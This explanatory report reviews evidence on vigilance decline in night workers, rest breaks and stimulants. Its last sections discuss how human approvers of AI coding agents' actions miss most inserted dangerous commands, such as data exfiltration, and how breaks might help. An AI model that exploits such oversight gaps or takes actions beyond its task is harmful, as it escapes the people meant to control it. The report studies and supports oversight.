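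Patients scanned at 4 a.m. may also be sicker than daytime patients, or their scans harder to read. Giving radiologists the same kind of test before and after a night shift avoids this problem. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 20 bone X-rays per session. Their diagnostic performance was worse when they were fatigued after a night shift, and they reported less energy and more sleepiness. This suggests that night shifts do impair radiologists, but they had both worked a full shift and stayed up all night, so either or both could explain the result.

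### Accidents between breaks

Factory records can help separate the effect of time since the last break from the effects of hours on duty and hours awake, because workers take several breaks in a shift while the other two keep increasing. The night-shift studies can't separate them. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, used three years of accident records from a large engineering company. Science Blog's *More frequent rest breaks could reduce industrial accidents* (2003) identifies the site as a British car assembly plant where people worked in two-hour spells, with breaks of 10, 15 and 45 minutes.

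The risk of an accident in the last half hour of a two-hour spell of work was 2.08 times the risk in the first half hour (confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). The published summary calls this the last half hour "of a shift", but according to a later paper, the pattern occurred in each spell. After every break, the risk returned to near its starting level and then doubled again, on both day and night shifts. If hours on duty had been the main cause, the later spells should have been more dangerous than the earlier ones.

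The steady rise did not appear in later data. *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk* (Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues, 2006) covers 4,645 injuries among about 4,250 shift workers at two other engineering plants. Risk rose from the first half hour after a break to the second but did not keep rising. Interviews with 407 people who had injured their hands in various jobs gave a similar result. At the plants, the pattern was again the same on morning, afternoon and night shifts, so Tucker and colleagues suspect monotony or stress more than sleepiness. They also warn that the benefit of a break may be short-lived in some jobs.

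This early rise followed by a plateau resembles the vigilance decrement. Schumann and colleagues describe early experiments with a similar pattern. People did mental arithmetic for four to eight hours, and their performance declined after 30 to 60 minutes and then stayed low. If detection behaves the same way, cutting a continuous eight-hour watch to six hours would remove two hours of poor detection without improving detection in the hours that remain.

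Accidents are only a rough measure of missed signals, though. A worker can get hurt without overlooking anything, for instance by taking a risk to save time, and most overlooked signals injure nobody. Factory records also omit the hazards that workers noticed and avoided, so researchers can't calculate a hit rate or d′. At the two plants in the 2006 study, 90 percent of the injuries were minor, such as bruises. Reports fell sharply in the last half hour of the shift at one plant, perhaps because workers didn't want to fill in forms in their free time.

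Injury data on night work are also inconsistent. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites a relative risk of 1.3 for night shifts across several industries and 1.81 in hospitals. In *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, hospital employees had no more injuries than usual on night shifts (odds ratio 0.98), but more on shifts of at least 12 hours (1.23) and on a shift the day after a night shift (1.33). The last figure suggests that lost sleep can do harm after a night shift has ended, when a limit on that shift's length no longer helps.

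Train driving is closer to watchkeeping. According to Tucker and colleagues, a 2005 study by Spencer found that the rate at which drivers passed signals at danger rose steadily over the first 90 minutes of driving and then levelled off. Passing a signal at danger is a failure to respond to it, though a driver may also see the signal and brake too late.

The evidence for air traffic controllers is less clear. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds the literature on how long people should work without a break contradictory, perhaps because the studies cover different kinds of work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study that mixed simulated signals into live air traffic and found no decrement in 16 radar operators. The sample is too small to show that controllers can safely watch for hours, but the result is a reason not to set the limit on time at a radar position directly from experiments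 with Mackworth's clock.

### How much could a shorter shift prevent?

None of these studies randomly assigned people to shorter or longer shifts and counted the targets they missed. The recovery fraction can't be calculated either, because a shift limit doesn't restore a tired person's detection. The person goes home when the shift ends, and either someone else takes over or the work stops.

The American fellows' results give a rough upper bound on how many errors a shift limit might prevent. Suppose the hospital had ended each night shift halfway through and brought in a second fellow. If the rise in errors was entirely due to hours on duty, this change would have cut the error rate in the second half from 3.7 percent to 2.5 and prevented about 40 of the 240 night errors, or one in six. If the rise was entirely due to the time of day or to harder cases, the change would have prevented none,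 because the second fellow would have read the same scans at the same hours.

A second fellow who had slept until midnight might do better than one who had been awake since morning, even at the same hour. The benefit would then come from sleep, and a short shift without sleep beforehand would not provide the same protection. Hospitals can instead send the images to a radiologist in a time zone where it is day. Those who must stay awake usually use caffeine.

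Rules on hours work better in combination. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (2003) reports that safety declines over successive night shifts, with more hours on duty and with longer gaps between breaks, and argues that employers should consider these factors together. A long night shift with frequent breaks might be safer than a shorter one with few. Folkard and colleagues' "risk index" takes the same approach. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* lists its inputs as the type and length of the shift, the number of consecutive shifts, the time since the last break and the length of breaks. Folkard and colleagues also noticed that fatigue and accident risk follow different trends over working hours, so a roster that leaves people feeling less tired is not necessarily the safest.

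## Do caffeine and other stimulants restore detection?

Caffeine helps people who are short of sleep detect more at night, partly by keeping them from dozing off. It sometimes improves detection in rested people too, but there is little evidence that it slows the decline during a watch. Amphetamine did slow the decline on Mackworth's clock test, but it is a much riskier drug to give workers.

### What a drug trial has to separate

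Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a substance that builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. *Daily Caffeine Intake and the Effect of Caffeine on Pilots' Performance* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2023) reports that people notice the effects of coffee within 15 to 20 minutes and those of caffeine gum within 3 to 5. The body takes 4 to 6 hours to eliminate half the dose, though this varies because the enzyme that breaks down caffeine is five or six times as active in some people as in others.

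Caffeine trials with rested people test whether caffeine can raise detection above its normal level, while trials with people who have missed a night's sleep mainly test whether it offsets sleepiness. Regular coffee drinkers complicate both kinds of trial because researchers usually ask participants to avoid caffeine beforehand. If coffee drinkers arrive sluggish from withdrawal, the caffeine may only bring them back to normal. That effect would not help an employer whose staff already drink coffee all day.

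A drug can raise detection by the same amount throughout a watch, or it can make detection fall more slowly. Only the second effect counteracts the vigilance decrement, though both leave detection higher at the end of the watch than it would be without the drug.

Many drug trials can't show whether stimulants restore detection because their main test has no rare targets. In the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), people press a key as soon as a signal appears on a screen, typically every 2 to 10 seconds for 10 minutes. They respond to roughly 100 signals, whereas soldiers in one of the field trials below had six events to spot in two hours. Every PVT signal calls for the same response, and there are no harmless items to confuse it with, so the test gives no d′ or criterion. Its "lapses" are responses slower than half a second, not missed signals. The PVT is a good measure of sleepiness, but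 it doesn't test whether a screener can recognise a bomb.

### Amphetamine and the clock

Mackworth gave 24 men 10 mg of amphetamine an hour before a two-hour watch and compared their results with those from a watch without the drug. *Stimulant drugs and vigilance performance* (Koelega, 1993) lists signals as 0.7 percent of events, which agrees with the earlier estimate of one double jump in 150 movements. The drug increased hit rate and response speed, and reduced the decline in both.

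Koelega's entry for this experiment has no false alarm rates, so the men may have seen the jumps better or only become readier to report them. Two experiments from 1965 gave conflicting results on this question. In one by J. Mackworth, amphetamine lessened the fall in d′. In the other, by Loeb and colleagues, it helped maintain hits and affected the criterion over time, but not d′. A few other experiments showed no benefit.

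### Caffeine in rested people

Caffeine has often improved overall detection in vigilance experiments, but most of the experiments Koelega reviewed either found no effect on the decline in detection over time or did not report whether there was one. He complains that researchers often leave out the comparison that would show this.

Two of the better experiments in Koelega's review are by Lieberman and colleagues (1987). In each, 20 men listened for an hour to a series of sounds, of which 2 percent were targets. Caffeine raised hits without changing false alarms, and one experiment used only 64 mg, less than a typical cup of coffee. This suggests that caffeine improved discrimination, although false alarms may have been too rare for a small change to show. Koelega lists no result for the decline in detection over the hour in either experiment. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*,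 a later review, describes a similar result from Fine and colleagues. In their study, 24 rested young men gave more correct responses over two hours after taking 200 mg of caffeine.

Foxe, Morie and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the effects of caffeine and theanine on the maintenance of vigilance*, did examine the decline. They recruited 27 people and analysed the results of 21, who each came in on four days and took 50 mg of caffeine, theanine (another compound found in tea), both or neither. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants pressed a button for every digit except 3, but here the digits ran in order from 1 to 9, so participants could predict each 3. They completed 13 blocks of about four minutes, with another task and a short break after most blocks.

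On the placebo, people wrongly pressed for about a tenth of the 3s at the start and a sixth by the fourth block, after which the rate levelled off. Caffeine reduced these errors by 30 percent, and the reduction did not change over time. With that reduction, a rise from 10 to 16.7 percent would become a rise from 7 to 11.7 percent. Errors would still increase by two thirds, so caffeine improved performance but did not prevent the decline. The recovery fraction would be misleading here because it would be 0.75 when measured against the start of the placebo session, even though caffeine reduced errors by the same proportion before anyone had begun to tire.

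Withdrawal is unlikely to explain the benefit, because 14 of the 21 people drank no tea or coffee. But the digit 3 was far from rare, appearing once every nine digits, and the task required people to hold back a habitual response.

van Bergen, van Miltenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Caffeine effects of a cup of coffee on vigilance and attention*, came closer to working conditions and found less. In a preregistered trial, 35 civil pilots, some still in training, drank a cup of regular coffee (about 98 mg of caffeine) before one session and decaffeinated coffee before another. They then spent half an hour on a computer simulation of cockpit work, in which they had to steer, manage fuel, respond to warning lights and answer radio calls. Afterwards they did the PVT and a listening test. Regular coffee made no significant difference to their speed on the PVT or in responding to the warning lights.

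The listening test measured detection more directly, though a third of the sounds were targets. The pilots' d′ was 4.18 after regular coffee and 4.01 after decaffeinated. This difference was not significant in the planned test (p = .082), although Van Bergen and colleagues describe it as an improvement in their summary. In the simulator, d′ was 4.23 after regular coffee and 4.22 after decaffeinated. The pilots answered 99.4 percent of the calls meant for them, so coffee could hardly have improved their detection.

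All the pilots were regular coffee drinkers who had gone without caffeine for at least 12 hours, so any relief from withdrawal should have made coffee look more effective. Coffee did seem to prevent some of the extra sleepiness that pilots otherwise reported in their second session, so it may have made the session easier without measurably improving their performance. However, the trial used 120 warning lights in half an hour, so it can't show whether coffee helps people who see one signal an hour.

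*Effects of caffeine intake and exercise intensity on executive and arousal vigilance* measured both of the abilities that Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish: spotting a rare target among lookalikes and reacting quickly to an obvious signal. Participants took 5 mg of caffeine per kilogram of body weight, or 350 mg for someone weighing 70 kg. During moderate exercise, caffeine made them react faster and lapse less often, but it did not make them better at detecting the rare targets. This is direct evidence that caffeine can improve speed without improving detection, although people sitting at a screen might respond differently.

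### People kept awake at night

The evidence for caffeine is stronger in people who are short of sleep. Irwin, Khalesi Taharoom and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of acute caffeine consumption following sleep loss*, pooled results from 45 publications. Caffeine raised accuracy on attention tests by 0.68 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.88). For response time, the paper gives an estimate of 0.86 with an interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The estimate falls outside its own interval, so at least one of these numbers must be a misprint. Both estimates combine different attention tests, so they are a poor guide to how much caffeine would help someone looking for rare targets.

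Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, compared caffeine with modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness. On three separate nights, 32 volunteers from the Royal Netherlands Air Force took 300 mg of caffeine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo just after midnight, typically after 17 hours awake. At intervals until 8 a.m., they did a 10-minute test in which they used a joystick to keep one dot beneath another. The upper dot showed a square and a diamond, alternating every second, and the volunteers had to press a button whenever a hexagon appeared instead.

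People missed significantly fewer hexagons on caffeine or modafinil than on the placebo at 6 and 8 a.m., but not earlier. Their PVT performance was already better at 2 a.m., so someone who used the PVT to judge detection would have dated the benefit four hours too early. Modafinil lasts longer than caffeine, with a half-life of 12 to 15 hours, and by 8 a.m. it was better for PVT performance and sleepiness.

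The 2023 paper on daily caffeine intake comes from the same trial, so it isn't independent confirmation. It covers the 30 people who completed both the caffeine and placebo nights. The share of hexagons they missed rose significantly over the night on placebo but not on caffeine. That alone doesn't prove the two nights differed, but the 2022 paper tested the difference directly and found that the effect of treatment depended on the time of night, so caffeine did reduce the decline in detection from midnight to morning. This decline comes from lost sleep and the time of day. The trial did not show whether caffeine reduced any decline within each 10-minute test.

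Participants could drink coffee as usual until 5 p.m., and their normal caffeine intake ranged from none to 770 mg a day. If caffeine had worked mainly by relieving withdrawal, heavy users should have gained the most. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues found no sign that habitual intake made a difference, though 30 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

The blinding was less secure than the researchers thought. On 54 of 94 nights, participants correctly guessed which treatment they had taken, whereas chance alone would give about 31. They may have recognised the drugs by their effects. The weak blinding is a bigger problem for their ratings of sleepiness than for the number of hexagons they missed.

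### Soldiers on watch

Two military trials used tasks much closer to real watchkeeping. In *Caffeine maintains vigilance and improves run times during night operations* (2005), 31 Special Forces soldiers did a 90-minute observation task in the evening and repeated it twice between 2 and 6 a.m. The caffeine and placebo groups both scored 77 percent in the evening. During the night, the 15 soldiers on placebo fell to 54 and then 51 percent, while the 16 who chewed gum containing 200 mg of caffeine before each watch stayed at their evening level.

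Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014), in *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, followed 20 Special Forces soldiers through three nights of work, with up to four hours for sleep each afternoon. Ten took 200 mg of caffeine four times a night, and the others took a placebo. Twice a night, the soldiers watched a building from nearly 200 metres away for two hours. An event lasting about five seconds occurred there once in every 20 minutes, and they earned up to three points for recording what it was, where and when. The caffeine group averaged 10.8 of the 18 possible points and the placebo group 6.1.

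Much of this difference probably came from sleep during the watch. Soldiers on the placebo estimated that they slept for 62 of the 120 minutes, and those on caffeine for 20. If the events were spread evenly, the placebo group was awake for events worth about 8.6 points and the caffeine group for events worth about 15. On that assumption, the placebo group earned 71 percent of the points available while they were awake, and the caffeine group 72 percent. Drowsy people can't estimate their own sleep precisely, and the soldiers lay too still for the estimates to be checked with their wrist monitors. But these figures are not evidence that caffeine made the soldiers more observant while they were awake.

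That is still a large benefit for anyone who has to keep watch overnight, but it matters much less for a rested screener who misses a bomb while looking straight at the image.

Kamimori and colleagues also gave the soldiers the PVT. Those on caffeine responded faster but had as many lapses as those on the placebo. PVT lapses therefore did not reflect caffeine's benefit to observation, where it raised the score by three quarters. In a test of logical reasoning, the caffeine group answered in 1.9 seconds instead of 2.5, but got slightly fewer answers right (30 of 32, compared with 31).

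Only Mackworth's experiment combined rare targets with a clear result for the decline during a watch:

| Trial | Drug | Targets | Effect on detection | Less decline during a watch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth, in Koelega's review | 10 mg amphetamine | 0.7% of movements | more hits | yes |
| Foxe and colleagues | 50 mg caffeine | one digit in nine | 30% fewer errors | no, the same benefit throughout |
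| van Bergen and colleagues | 98 mg caffeine | one sound or radio call in three | none significant | unclear |
| Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues | 300 mg caffeine or 200 mg modafinil | hexagons at random intervals | fewer misses at 6 and 8 a.m. | unclear; less decline over the night |
| *Caffeine maintains vigilance and improves run times during night operations* | 200 mg caffeine before each watch | activity to observe in the field | 77%, against 54% and 51% | unclear; no decline over the night |
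| Kamimori and colleagues | 800 mg caffeine a night | one event per 20 minutes | 10.8 points, against 6.1 | unclear |

Caffeine offsets only some of the effects of sleep loss. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a meta-analysis of trials in military personnel, concludes that moderate doses can counter declines in vigilance and some other mental abilities, but recommends combining caffeine with measures such as brief naps and task rotation. Neuroscience News' *Don’t Count on Caffeine to Fight Sleep Deprivation* describes an experiment in which sleep-deprived people did both the PVT and a task that required keeping their place in a series of steps. Caffeine counteracted the decline on the PVT but had no significant effect on the other task for most people, so someone following a checklist at 4 a.m. may feel much better after a coffee and still skip a step.

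### Dose and later sleep

More caffeine does not necessarily improve detection. Foxe and colleagues found a benefit at 50 mg, about the amount in a cup of tea. In the Dutch trial, participants' blood caffeine levels did not predict their performance. Four blood samples a night may have been too few to reveal a relationship, but the result does not support taking another tablet whenever performance slips.

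Side effects become more likely as the dose rises. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues report that doses below 200 mg, about two cups of coffee, cause few or no side effects. Higher doses can cause nausea, jitteriness and nervousness, and people with high blood pressure, epilepsy or stomach ulcers may need to avoid caffeine. Kamimori and colleagues note that doses of around 400 mg may make the hands less steady, though caffeine did not affect the soldiers' shooting in their trial.

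Lost sleep is a more serious drawback for shift workers. In the Dutch trial, the typical caffeine level at 8 a.m., when a night worker might be going home to bed, was still almost two thirds of the level at 3 a.m. Kamimori's soldiers slept for 65 minutes during their daytime rest if they had taken caffeine, compared with 115 minutes on the placebo. Those who took caffeine still performed better on all three nights. Kamimori and colleagues could not tell whether this advantage would last longer, since tolerance might develop and the lost sleep would add up.

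Tired people may also misjudge how much caffeine has helped them. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues cite studies in which pilots who took caffeine tended to be too optimistic about their performance. A screener who skips a break because they feel alert after a coffee could perform worse than they would have without it.

There is less evidence that modafinil improves detection. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, 11 military student pilots took two 200 mg doses and did better on the PVT at 2 and 4 a.m. Some consistently benefited more than others, which is useful for deciding who might take it, but the test again measured reactions to frequent signals.

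### Coffee by choice and drugs by policy

A worker who drinks coffee can choose the dose, stop if it makes them shaky, and avoid it before bed. An employer who plans rosters around staff taking caffeine removes much of that choice. People who can't tolerate it must then either take it anyway or work the same roster without it. Staff who already drink several cups a day may gain little from being told to drink coffee.

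Armed forces rely on stimulants in some circumstances. The Dutch air force allows its crews to take 300 mg caffeine tablets in flight, and Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues report that the air forces of Singapore, the United States, India and France have approved modafinil for fatigue. Military pilots sometimes have to fly at night even if they haven't slept, whereas an airport or hospital can usually bring in someone who has slept.

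Military guidance from the Second World War set similar limits on Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine. As reproduced in Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, it warned against regular use and allowed the drug only in emergencies likely to end within 12 hours, which would rule out using it at a checkpoint that is short of staff every night.

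## Do people who approve AI agents' actions get worse as a session goes on?

The largest controlled test so far suggests that approvers do get worse during a session, but also that they let most of the dangerous actions through from the start. Approvers are mostly software developers. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes and runs code for them, and shows an approval prompt before steps that could do damage, such as running a command or changing a file.

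### What an approval prompt asks

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) say in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. The developer has to work out what the command would do and whether it fits the task, and the text may not be enough to tell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

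People may not read the information even when it is available. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players allow or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. The command they most often got wrong was "npm run analyze". About 65 percent of players who saw it approved it, although the log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server.

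Approving an agent's actions is like Mackworth's clock test in that the events to catch are rare, but the two tasks have little else in common. The agent waits for an answer, so a developer who looks away for a minute misses nothing. The developer also has to respond to every prompt, and misses a dangerous command by pressing "allow", whereas Mackworth's observers missed a signal by doing nothing. When nearly every prompt is harmless, pressing "allow" can become a habit, much like pressing the key in the laboratory task where people respond to every digit except 3.

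Baggage screening is a closer match, because screeners largely set their own pace and must pass or report every bag. But a screener at the X-ray has only one job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people using an agent must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. Screeners also learn at once whether they missed an inserted threat, while a developer who lets an agent copy a password to an outside server may never find out.

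Approval prompts can arrive as quickly as the bags that screeners check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Taken literally, that is six prompts a minute. Meuter and Lacherez found that screeners' detection declined when they saw more than 5.4 images a minute.

### A dangerous command in every session

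Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

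The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which judges actions in the user's place, blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Anthropic sells the product that contains this check, and it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. That makes the missing details more important, though it isn't a reason to dismiss the result.

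One of them is the false alarm rate, without which we can't tell lost sensitivity from a stricter criterion for refusing. Suppose testers refused 3 percent of harmless prompts early on. With a hit rate of 17 percent, that gives a sensitivity (d′) of 0.93. If they later refused only 0.5 percent of harmless prompts, the same d′ would produce a hit rate of 5 percent. A stricter criterion could therefore account for the entire decline.

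Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the position depended on how the session went, the testers who met the command late may have differed from the others from the start. For example, someone who approves everything without reading reaches the 50th prompt sooner than someone who studies each command, so careless testers could be overrepresented among those tested late. The hit rate would then fall with the number of prompts even if no individual got worse.

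Anthropic also does not give the number of testers at each stage. If no stage had a hit rate above 17 percent, at most about 300 people saw the command after 50 prompts, since a larger group would have pulled the average below 13.6 percent. At a hit rate of 5 percent, only 15 of 300 people would catch it, so the 5 percent figure is imprecise. The difference between 17 and 5 percent is still too large to attribute to chance unless the late group was very small.

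It is hard to say whether developers would do better on their own projects. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is also unclear, because Anthropic calls them "professional testers", while the chart that the programmer Willison (2026) describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* labels them "paid developers".

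Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, though he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks. It seems right to treat the 13.6 percent catch rate the same way, accepting that approval prompts offer little protection but wanting the exact figure confirmed. Even if developers caught twice as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve almost three quarters of them.

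### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. These high approval rates aren't evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, so the figures also leave out many of the least patient users.

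Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they clearly read and resist some of what the agent proposes. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent can't be compared with the 13.6 percent as a rate of catching danger.

Similarly, developers can review an agent's code carefully but not its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 percent did, and the difference was not significant. Developers who care about quality may concentrate on the code because they will have to keep working with it, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace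 in the code.

### Reviewers who soften over months

People who review agents' code have also become more lenient, but over a much longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests that AI agents submitted to open-source projects over seven months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. Each of the 400 reviewers had handled at least ten of these pull requests.

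Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history into an early and a late part and found that approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews. Between the first tenth of reviews and the last, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, while 28 percent became less so.

Reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so they probably weren't easier to check. But the agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it.

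To tell justified trust from habit, Yu and colleagues looked at how much reviewers wrote. Comments on specific lines fell 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were inspecting less and approving by reflex.

The drop in comments doesn't independently show that reviewers looked less carefully, because a reviewer who is happy with the code has less to write. If approvals never came with comments, the 72 percent of early reviews that were not approvals would have averaged 1.40 comments each. If that average held while their share fell to 58 percent, comments per review would fall to 0.81 overall, which would account for nearly the whole observed drop. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise in approvals explains less of the drop than this.

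The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer queues and spent less of that time inspecting code, though the data contain only the delay.

A change over months needs a different remedy from a change within a session. These reviewers became more lenient despite many nights of sleep between their first reviews and their last, so a ten-minute break is unlikely to reverse the change. Claude Code users also change slowly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

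### Tired, trusting or in a hurry?

Rest breaks are the obvious remedy only if time on task causes the decline, and there is little evidence that it does. Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes. Fifty prompts take about eight minutes if they arrive every 10 seconds and 100 minutes if they arrive every two minutes, so the timing of the decline can't be compared with that of the decline on a clock test. Anthropic also doesn't report whether testers who paused did better afterwards. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how a reviewer's reliability changes with the number of requests, but the curve comes from a simulation, and the paper leaves measuring real reviewers to future work.

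Learned trust would produce the same decline, and a rest would not erase it. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect that the next will be harmless too. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

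Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 percent of developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because frequent users may hear about more incidents and also approve more.

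Haste could keep detection low from the first prompt, because every prompt a developer reads delays the software they are trying to finish. One of Salerno's interviewees said that, with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing and simply test the result. In the browser game, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and more towards the end. They may have been tiring, or they may have been rushing because time was running out.

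The rarity of bad actions probably matters more, because it makes people reluctant from the start to report one. People do much better when bad actions are common. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no software background approved or refused each action in a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages.

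| Test | People | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions refused | Harmless or required actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | one per session | 13.6% | not given |
| Yan | 34 without a software background | 39% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| scalex.dev | players in over 40,000 games | about 34% | about 66% | no overall figure |

Yan's participants caught more than half of the bad actions while spending only about 142 seconds on all 18 actions, or about eight seconds each. Some of their misses were not really errors. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind.

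Players of the game missed 12 percent of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The players did better partly because they blocked too much. In 45 percent of cases, they blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files. Only about a fifth of them caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

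These tests differed in more than rarity. Yan described each action in plain language instead of showing a command, and the game warned players to expect threats. Still, the results suggest that people don't miss dangerous actions simply because they can't recognise them. Rarity and haste probably cause most of the misses early in a session, and trust probably causes more as harmless prompts accumulate. Time on task may contribute to the later decline, but the results of these studies can be explained without it.

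### How much could a break bring back?

On the generous assumption that time on task caused the whole decline in Anthropic's study and that a break reversed all of it (a recovery fraction of 1), the hit rate late in a session would rise from 5 percent to 17. People would then catch more than three times as many dangerous commands, but they would still approve about 83 percent of them.

The gain over a whole session would be smaller, because many testers met the dangerous command before their performance had fallen far. If all 1,053 testers had performed at the early catch rate of 17 percent, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143. Breaks that kept everyone at that early rate would have prevented about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 percent.

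The early figure may understate how well people do when fresh, because it averages over an unstated number of prompts and may already include part of the decline. But even if testers would have caught 30 percent of dangerous commands at the first prompt, a break that restored this level would still leave 70 percent approved. Breaks can help airport screeners much more, because screeners caught about 87 percent of inserted threats early in a session, and a break could return them to that level.

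## How could breaks, rotation and limits be set for people who approve agent actions?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of breaks or rotation for people who approve AI agents' actions, so a schedule for them has to be based on figures from other kinds of work. Those figures are easier to apply to a dedicated reviewer, whose whole job is to answer prompts from agents that other people use, because an employer can roster that person much as an airport rosters screeners. A developer who approves their own agent's actions has nobody to take over from them and can often turn the prompts off.

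*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, recommends enforced breaks, task rotation, and shifts that spread long-running or high-stakes oversight across several people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends capping each reviewer's workload, with separate caps for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the cap, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

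Neither paper gives the length of a break or a maximum number of prompts, and neither tests its proposals. According to Big Medium's *When using AI leads to brain fry*, researchers who studied mental fatigue from AI use also want limits on human oversight of agents, like the norms for how many people a manager supervises. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rejects any universal threshold for review time and advises teams to measure their own review process and recalibrate when the agents or workload change. The numbers below are therefore starting points for a team to check against its own records.

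### Count prompts as well as minutes

With only a time limit, one reviewer might answer ten prompts in 20 minutes and another 120. Anthropic's testers caught 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is some reason to limit the number of prompts too. A cautious employer might end each stint of reviewing after 20 minutes or 25 prompts, whichever comes first. Both numbers are extrapolations. The 20 minutes comes from European airports, and 25 is half the number of prompts after which Anthropic measured the lower rate.

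To illustrate what such breaks might achieve, suppose the catch rate falls evenly from 17 to 5 percent over the first 50 prompts and then stays flat. The first 50 prompts average 11 percent and the next 150 average 5, so a session of 200 averages (50 × 11 + 150 × 5) / 200 = 6.5 percent. If a break after every 25 prompts fully restored the catch rate, the rate would never fall below 11 percent and would average 14. The last column of the table assumes that each break restores only half of what the reviewer has lost since the start of the session.

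| Break after every | Breaks in 200 prompts | Average catch rate, full recovery | Average catch rate, half recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| no breaks | 0 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 50 prompts | 3 | 11.0% | 7.6% |
| 25 prompts | 7 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 prompts | 19 | 15.8% | 13.6% |

If each break only partly restores vigilance, frequent breaks work better than infrequent ones. That is a reason to prefer a one-minute pause every ten prompts to a long rest every 50, provided a minute is long enough to help. Jenkins's results with 30-second interruptions suggest it might be, but his observers were watching a clock, not approving agent actions.

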